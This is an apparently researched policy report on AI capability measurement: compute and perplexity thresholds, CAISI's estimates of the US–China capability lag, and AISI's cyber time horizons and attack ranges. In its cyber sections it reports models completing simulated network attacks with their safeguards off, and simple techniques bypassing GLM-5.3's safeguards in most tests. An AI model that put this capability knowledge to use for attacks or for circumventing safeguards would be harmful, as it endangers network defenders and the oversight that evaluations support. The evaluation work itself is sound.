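The capability that a fixed compute threshold stands for gradually changes, partly because algorithms improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, though plausibly anywhere from 5 to 14. At the eight-month rate, a level of performance that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

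A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained six small open models on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by its large reasoning model R1. The version with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. A regulator who looks only at the small model's own training run misses most of the computing behind its abilities. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

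Training compute does not include the computing power a model uses to answer questions. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 88 percent when it used 172 times as much computing power to answer, with no change in its training compute.

Specialised models can be far smaller still. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, over 3,000 times less than the EU threshold. For this reason, the 2023 executive order set a separate, lower threshold for biological models, though AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below that one too.

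Compute thresholds also cause false alarms. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That puts it over the EU threshold, although much smaller models now outperform it.

### The case for a first filter

Developers had trained more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts, with 90 percent intervals, that the total will reach 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator using this forecast to plan its staff could be off by a factor of three.

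Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. However, developers would need to know how much compute their rivals had used, and an efficient model could still fall below the threshold.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter. They argue that more compute generally means more capability when the differences in scale are large. Compute is also easy to measure, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs. Regulators would use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, and would base any restrictions on tests of those models.

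Using compute as a first filter is easy to defend when the threshold is low and the duties attached are light. A developer whose model is wrongly caught loses some time on paperwork and testing, whereas a dangerous model that is missed may go unexamined. Anthropic's figures suggest that 10²⁶ is now too high for this purpose. The EU's threshold is lower, and the EU can also add models that fall below it. The case is much weaker for a law that would ban or license models by compute alone.

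### The proposal to limit perplexity

In late November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a stand-in that is closer to the model itself. He proposed that the industry set shared limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Labs would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. On 30 November chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safety techniques improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

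To calculate perplexity, testers run the model on text it has not seen and record the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln p is the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower is better for both. OpenAI tests its models on private code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.69 and 2.14. A perplexity of 2.14 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.14 equally likely tokens.

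Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, because a better algorithm that saves compute still shows up as a lower loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it takes no account of reinforcement learning. The figures below compare loss with Anthropic's capability index, a general score on which higher is better. They come from the reply, as collected in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

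| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's own models show a smaller mismatch between loss and capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. The wider trend also fits Kaplan's point. The best score on a separate index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the labs' growing focus on reinforcement learning.

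Kaplan also objects that labs under a limit could change the reported loss by adjusting the training mix or the format of the test. They could also stop improving pretraining and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The computer export rules had a similar weakness, because they limited single machines but left buyers free to build clusters. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and would place outside evaluators inside the labs.

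According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's essays don't name an outside verifier. Each lab calculates loss on its own code, so Kaplan considers only the slopes of the curves comparable. A loss limit of 0.76 would therefore mean something different at OpenAI than at Anthropic. To enforce a common limit, a government would need its own test text, kept secret from every lab, and access to each model right after pretraining. It would also have to score models per character instead of per token, because companies divide text into tokens differently.

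## Benchmark suites and the gap between countries

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Unlike pretraining loss, which is measured before a model is finished, they test the finished product. Governments use them to compare one country's models with another's. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI, the American testing centre, to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI reports the result as a capability lag, the number of months between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival that matches it.

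Ministers can understand a lag in months without knowing about the tests behind it, but the estimated lag depends heavily on which tests are used. Published estimates for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro range from two to eight months.

### One score from many tests

CAISI borrowed its method, item response theory, from educational testing. AI models take the place of students, and benchmark tasks take the place of exam questions. In the version that CAISI (2026) used to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

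p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of passes and failures, so nobody has to decide beforehand which tasks are hard. Models don't all have to take the same tests. CAISI's fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro came from nine of those benchmarks. The missing results in such a table need careful handling because they are not random, as the Stanford AIMS Lab points out in its textbook on AI measurement.

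The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are e^(θ − δ), so when two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities. CAISI rescales the abilities it publishes so that each additional 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The gap of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, so by this formula GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are 3^2.3, or roughly 12, times DeepSeek's.

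GPT-5.5 therefore has about 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task, which is a much smaller gap than 12 times the success rate. The statistical model predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed about 93 percent of the time on tasks DeepSeek solves half the time, and 58 percent of the time on tasks DeepSeek solves 10 percent of the time. On tasks DeepSeek solves 90 percent of the time, the predicted success rates are nearly the same.

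To convert scores into months, CAISI plots each country's best models by release date and finds when American models reached the Chinese model's score. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, the American frontier gained 460 points in about eight and a half months, or 54 points a month. At that rate, the margin of error on DeepSeek's score, 28 points either way, would equal about half a month.

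### Eight months or two

DeepSeek's own technical report, using tests that DeepSeek chose, found V4 Pro about as good as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, which means it had three times the odds of solving a given task. The choice of tests can explain the six-month disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI, which is too large to come from a random error of half a month.

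CAISI gives its five domains equal weight and divides each domain's weight equally among the benchmarks in that domain. The shares below come from applying that rule to the nine benchmarks in the DeepSeek evaluation.

| Domain | Benchmark | Share of weight | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 71% | 32% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 20% | 79% | 46% |
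| Software engineering | PortBench | 10% | 78% | 44% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 10% | 81% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 10% | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 96% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 6.7% | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 6.7% | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 6.7% | 99% | 96% |

DeepSeek's report left out the first three benchmarks in the table. GPT-5.5 leads by 33 to 39 percentage points on those three and by no more than 7 on the other six. CAISI's rule gives these three half the weight. If every benchmark counted equally, they would have a third of the weight, and the estimated lag would probably be shorter.

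Two of the three are held-out tests, whose tasks developers should not have seen. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles semi-private, so a few outside parties may have seen them. The cyber benchmark consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges from an Arizona State University platform. DeepSeek's 32 percent on it, which carries a fifth of the weight, is an estimate that CAISI calculated from a subset of the tasks. Item response models are good at estimating full scores this way. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes earlier work by Kipnis and colleagues that cut six benchmarks to under 3 percent of their 28,632 questions.

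Chinese models had shown a similar pattern before. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), the gap between the best American model and DeepSeek V3.1 was widest in software engineering and cyber. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 93 percent on a mathematics test where GPT-5 scored 92, but only 40 percent to GPT-5's 74 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges (CAISI, 2025). A single ability score combines a gap that has nearly closed with one that is still wide. Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models at the research institute Ai2, argues on Interconnects against averaging across a suite, because an average can hide one dramatically different result.

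### Objections to CAISI's method

Private tests are hard to game but also hard to check. DeepSeek can't examine PortBench for faulty tasks, and CAISI can't publish the tasks without spoiling the test. Evidence from outside government suggests that private tests reveal part of the gap that public ones miss. *How far behind are open models* (2026) compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, measuring how long open models took to match each score after a closed model first reached it. The lag was 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones. One explanation is that developers of open models train on public test questions or very similar tasks.

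Private tests may also exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can lower the scores if they set the models up incorrectly. CAISI avoided this by hosting DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on cloud hardware and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result.

The charge that CAISI picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad is harder to settle. CAISI states that it committed to its suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. If so, it didn't drop tests on which DeepSeek did well, but the suite may still not be the right one. Somebody had to decide that hacking deserves three times the weight of any one mathematics test. The suite also changes between evaluations. Only four of the eight benchmarks used for Kimi K2 Thinking were among the nine used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. There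 are good reasons to replace old tests, especially saturated ones, on which models score too high to be told apart. If CAISI published a dated list of benchmarks before each evaluation, outsiders could check that it had committed to them in advance.

Politics makes such a check more valuable. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." DeepSeek has an interest in the results too. The Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter *Design* notes that developers have every incentive to optimise for a benchmark once their reputation or funding depends on it.

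The cost comparison depends even more on which American model the tester chooses. CAISI excluded American models that were significantly worse on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than that model on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. AISI, the British testing body, compared DeepSeek with Opus 4.5 because the two were about equally good at short cyber tasks. On tasks that both reliably solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus $12.50, a saving of 98 percent. CAISI's comparison makes sense for a buyer looking for the cheapest adequate model, while AISI's is more informative for someone worried about inexpensive hacking.

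### The same models on other instruments

CAISI measures the gap between two countries, while most other estimates measure the gap between open-weight and closed models. The two gaps have been nearly the same in practice, because the best open models have mostly been Chinese and the best closed ones American, but they can differ. In December 2026, for example, the strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models, a gap within one country.

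Comparing estimates for the same model removes the effect of its release date. Two models have enough estimates to compare: DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers both. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate results for overall and cyber capability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculated lags from a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

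| Measurement | DeepSeek V4 Pro, lag in months | GLM-5.2, lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's choice of tests | about 2 | – |
| General index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 | 4 |
| Cyber, all tests (CAISI) | – | 4 |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | over 7 | just under 7 |
| All five domains (CAISI for DeepSeek, CAISI for GLM) | 8 | 6 |

Both governments match GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on cyber, which puts it four months behind. They reached that result separately, so it is one of the more reliable figures here. AISI's four-month figure comes from short tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI also reports a seven-month gap for the same model, based on a simulated attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. It treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. AISI also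 can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

Results for Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, diverged more. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026. On 35 benchmarks chosen by the company, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). It also ranked third on Artificial Analysis' general index. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for which they asked models to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, above GLM-5.2's 24. The leading American models averaged 76 percent with their safeguards switched off, as The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by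 a wide margin*. They gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned from the outputs of Anthropic's models, as the White House science adviser has alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about hacking. This may explain Kimi K3's cyber results, but it doesn't apply to all Chinese models, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber than overall.

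Later estimates are no closer together. In October 2026, the best open model on a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about where closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on a general index. Estimates based on time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes at a given success rate, fall in between. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of about 4.4 months for general tasks, and Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months for hacking, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

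### Where the spread comes from

Most of the difference between the testers' estimates of the lag comes from their choice of tasks. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which all the testers examined within about three months of its release, that choice changes the estimate by up to six months. Other differences between the testers contributed, but AISI's own estimates for GLM-5.2 differ by three months.

Unequal computing budgets can matter just as much. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Hacking time horizons have been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget had the same effect as about ten months of progress, more than any lag in the table. Testers who gave one side the larger budget could create or erase the whole gap. Equal budgets mostly remove the problem. AISI raised its limit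 on short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, and each open model still matched the same closed models as before. In the simulated attack, though, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled while Opus continued, so a test that stopped at step 11 would have found them equal.

Elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's best performance, probably accounts for less. AISI made no special effort with the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. On CAISI's scale, American models gain 54 points a month, which multiplies their odds of success by about 1.3. If better prompts and tools raised DeepSeek's odds by a third and did nothing for the American models, its lag would shrink by about a month.

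Measuring at a later date can add another month or so to the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the model it matched had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Raschka measures it from the date a closed model becomes publicly available, and points out that companies may have had equally strong models in private for longer.

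Matching models to release dates can also produce large jumps in the estimated lag. On Epoch AI's general index, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November. A difference of about two points therefore determines whether Kimi K2.6 matches a model five months older or eight months older, and its confidence interval, 148 to 159, includes both of those models' scores. Epoch reduces this problem by averaging over many days. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January.

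### What policy can rest on the lag

A government that wants to know whether its chip controls are working would ask whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Measurements of this conflict, so an official who claims the gap is closing and an opponent who claims the opposite can each cite a respectable chart. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, while Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. On the 17 benchmarks in *How far behind are open models*, the gap had been growing since January 2025, but in yaroslavvb's chart it shrank from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months.

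Extrapolating the lag is even riskier. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used the trend on Artificial Analysis' index to predict the day open models would catch up. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

Policies that would be right at either end of the range are easier to justify. None of these estimates puts the overall lag at zero or at several years. If a company holds back a closed model with dangerous capabilities, by choice or because a government requires it, defenders probably gain some months before an open model can do similar things. AISI calls this preparation time. A hospital that needs five months to replace a vulnerable system would finish in time if the lag is seven months, but not if it is four. Because finishing early does little harm, defenders should plan for the shorter lag.

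Events since AISI's analysis offer a rough check on it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. AISI cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump, but a lag of four to seven months would have put an open equivalent between August and November. On 14 August Z.ai said it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concluded that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had arrived. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100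 percent of the paper's simulated tests.

Epoch's index suggests a slower catch-up, because a lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 at the level of about February, some two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both findings can be right, because an open model may be able to build a complete attack, as Mythos Preview can, but do so less often or against fewer targets. In the simulated company network, for example, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, far fewer than the American models' 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying.

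## Cyberattack tests and the speed of progress

The Last Ones is the simulated company network that Kimi K3 broke through once in ten attempts. AISI built it as one of its cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. To estimate how fast the best models are improving, AISI uses a separate suite of hacking tasks that each test one skill. Defenders need that estimate as much as they need to know what models can do now, because they can use it to judge roughly how long they have to prepare.

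### From task results to a time horizon

In a narrow task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system and retrieve hidden text as proof. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the suite with 71 tasks. Models had five runs at each task, and the test software showed them whether they had succeeded.

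AISI defines each task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours.

Models generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. AISI fits a curve to this pattern, using a method from the research non-profit METR. A simple curve of this kind is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

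where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon at 80 percent is the value of t that makes p equal 0.8.

An invented model with h = 64 minutes and b = 1 would succeed on 50 percent of 64-minute tasks, 80 percent of 16-minute tasks and 20 percent of tasks that take a little over four hours. Its horizon would be 64 minutes at 50 percent reliability but 16 minutes at 80 percent, so a horizon means little without its success rate. AISI's recent figures use 80 percent, a higher success rate than an attacker who can keep trying may need.

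AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, as an example. AISI estimates that the model would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the suite and the model may use 2.5 million tokens on each. The 16 minutes describe how difficult the task is for a person, and the model may finish much faster or slower.

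The token limit keeps results comparable between old and new models. By 2026 it had also become necessary for calculating a horizon at all.

### The official doubling time

AISI measures the speed of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable model at each date. The curve gives a doubling time of d months, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. The table applies AISI's two published estimates of the doubling time to a starting horizon of 16 minutes.

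| AISI's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 1.6 hours | 9.2 hours |

After two years, a model could do a short morning's work at the slower rate and more than a full working day's at the faster one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. In May, AISI wrote that it could not yet tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

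The change from 8 months to 4.7 probably does not reflect a sudden acceleration over one winter. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which published the eight-month figure in December 2025, described it as an upper bound, so doubling could already have been quicker. Its chart starts in early 2023, when models could do tasks of less than ten minutes, and shows them doing tasks of over an hour by mid-2025. The 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, so some of the revision may come from leaving out the slower early years.

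AISI acknowledges that its estimates rest on little data. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few people have attempted them under timed conditions. A different six might have been easier or harder for AI. The trend is also fitted to few models, although no single one determines the result. Leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months for the period before Mythos Preview. That still leaves a range of 5.3 to 7.6 times for annual growth.

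Errors in the human times distort the trend only if they differ between short and long tasks. If every guess is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. But if experts exaggerate the times more for the hardest tasks, progress will look faster than it is, because only the newest models can do those tasks.

From METR's data on software engineering, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. METR's tasks are different and broader, so the agreement with AISI's own results makes it less likely that the trend is peculiar to AISI's tests. But both sets of tests use the same method, so they could share its faults.

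AISI calls the curve an imperfect model and "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Anyone who extends it to 2027 needs a reason to expect progress to continue at the same rate.

### When models pass every task

In spring 2026, the best models did so well on AISI's narrow suite that it could no longer measure how capable they were. Mythos Preview passed the six longest tasks on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it passed the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

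The method works only if models fail some of the tasks. An 80 percent horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80 percent, and for a model that almost never fails, that could be 15 hours or 150. AISI therefore could not calculate horizons for the newest models without the limit of 2.5 million tokens. The limit cuts models off before they finish, which produces enough failures to fit a curve, but the resulting horizon is lower than what the models can do.

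Even with the limit, the error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 extend very far upwards. AISI calculates them by randomly resampling its tasks and runs 1,000 times and re-estimating the horizon each time. When there are hardly any failures on long tasks, some samples produce extremely long horizons. A long upper bar therefore means that the test cannot rule out a much higher capability, not that the model performs erratically.

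The lower end is also somewhat uncertain. If a model can reliably do 80 percent of all possible eight-hour hacking tasks and can't do the rest, it has a 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent, chance of being able to do all six in a random selection. A perfect score on six tasks is therefore good evidence that the model is strong, but weak evidence that its success rate is well above 80 percent.

The token limit also affects the measured speed of progress, which is more serious for a government that plans around the doubling time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. A limit of 2.5 million therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This mattered little when models got stuck early, because with extra tokens they mostly repeated the same mistakes. McFadyen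 and colleagues found that newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a fixed limit understates their abilities more.

AISI estimated that a limit of 50 million tokens raises the time horizon of frontier models from about 2 hours to about 14. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that difference equals 13 months of progress. The 14-hour figure is a rough extrapolation because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the suite. For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60 percent steeper with the higher limit. If the same correction applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow about 17-fold a year. This calculation is also rough, because the two trends cover different periods, but it shows how much the official estimate of the pace of progress depends on the token limit, which AISI chose for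 convenience.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Cyber ranges are less artificial. A model gets a goal and a simulated network, and it has to plan, combine many skills and recover when something fails. AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the attacker starts with access to the network, and the designers have planted an attack route.

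Scores rose steadily at first. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8. The best single run, which had a larger budget, completed 22 steps.

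The later steps of the attack are harder, so the 22 steps completed in that run were a smaller share of the work than the count suggests. The paper estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack. By that measure, the best model had completed about 43 percent of the attack as of February 2026, and on Cooling Tower no model had got past step 3 of 7.

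In April, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, but it failed Cooling Tower. GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, also in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Both ranges went from unsolved to solved within about three months, and the last part of that improvement came from an update to a model AISI had already tested.

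AISI now estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours, up from 14, although the range still has 32 steps. The size of the revision shows that these times are judgements. AISI did not use the ranges to calculate time horizons because it had only two of them in May.

The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. In April AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to. AISI also warned that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and it began to build harder ranges.

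### Zero Energy

The hardest of these was Zero Energy, which simulated the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The American security company SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network followed many standard defensive practices and had no attack route planted in advance.

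OpenAI's models solved the test the first time AISI used it. The results below come from Constantin and from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The widely reported figures of five hours and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months that AISI's staff had worked on the range. As Thesis9 points out, the staff were building the test, not trying to pass it, so the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would take.

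The result surprised AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP report in Geo News.

Several features of the test limit what anyone can conclude from it. The range had automated protection but no security team, so the models did not have to hide from human defenders. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that some Windows protections did not work in the simulation, that its software lacked the latest security updates, and that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

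The most important limitation was an error in the network's configuration, which gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. The models had no passwords, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The next version of the range will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

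AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because more tokens, better tools or human guidance might have improved them. This is convincing for what the models can do once inside a network, but less so for breaking in from outside, because the configuration error spared them part of that work. They may well be able to do that part themselves, but Zero Energy has not tested it.

The range is also already saturated. Neither of the two Astra models failed a completed run, so the range can't show which one succeeds more often. But GPT-6.2 Astra needed about a third as much time and 40 percent as much money as the other. These figures are useful to security officials because more people can afford a cheap attack.

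A single range with a pass mark also makes progress look more abrupt than it may be. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every run, while GPT-6 Astra solved every completed one. The two models were much closer on a graded set of tests by the security company Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on challenges it labels easy, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". These challenges use real software and hardware, and they show that some hacking tests are still too hard for the best models. Both results are compatible with steady improvement that took GPT-6 Astra past the level that Zero Energy requires.

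### Direction, pace and ceiling

AISI's tests have been right about the direction of change every time, and they have usually given some warning. They showed models improving at multi-step attacks before any model could complete one. When Mythos Preview completed one, Anthropic had restricted the model to about 50 companies, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Officials therefore learned of the capability while few people could use it. The warning was shorter in the autumn, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, days before its launch, and published the result about two weeks after launch.

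Testers can use a range to detect a capability only after the range has been built. AISI was already running other tests on GPT-6 Astra in September. If that was the version that solved Zero Energy, a model capable of solving it existed at least two months before AISI announced the result.

The tests have been a much less reliable guide to the pace of progress. An official who planned around the eight-month doubling time in November 2025, when the true figure was 4.7 months, would have seen the capability expected in twelve months arrive in seven. Later models then improved faster than even the revised figure implied. The expectation for Zero Energy is harder to score, because Narayan and de Zoete described it only after the event and gave no probability. "Next year" could mean January 2027, which would make the error about seven weeks, or December 2027, which would make it more than a year.

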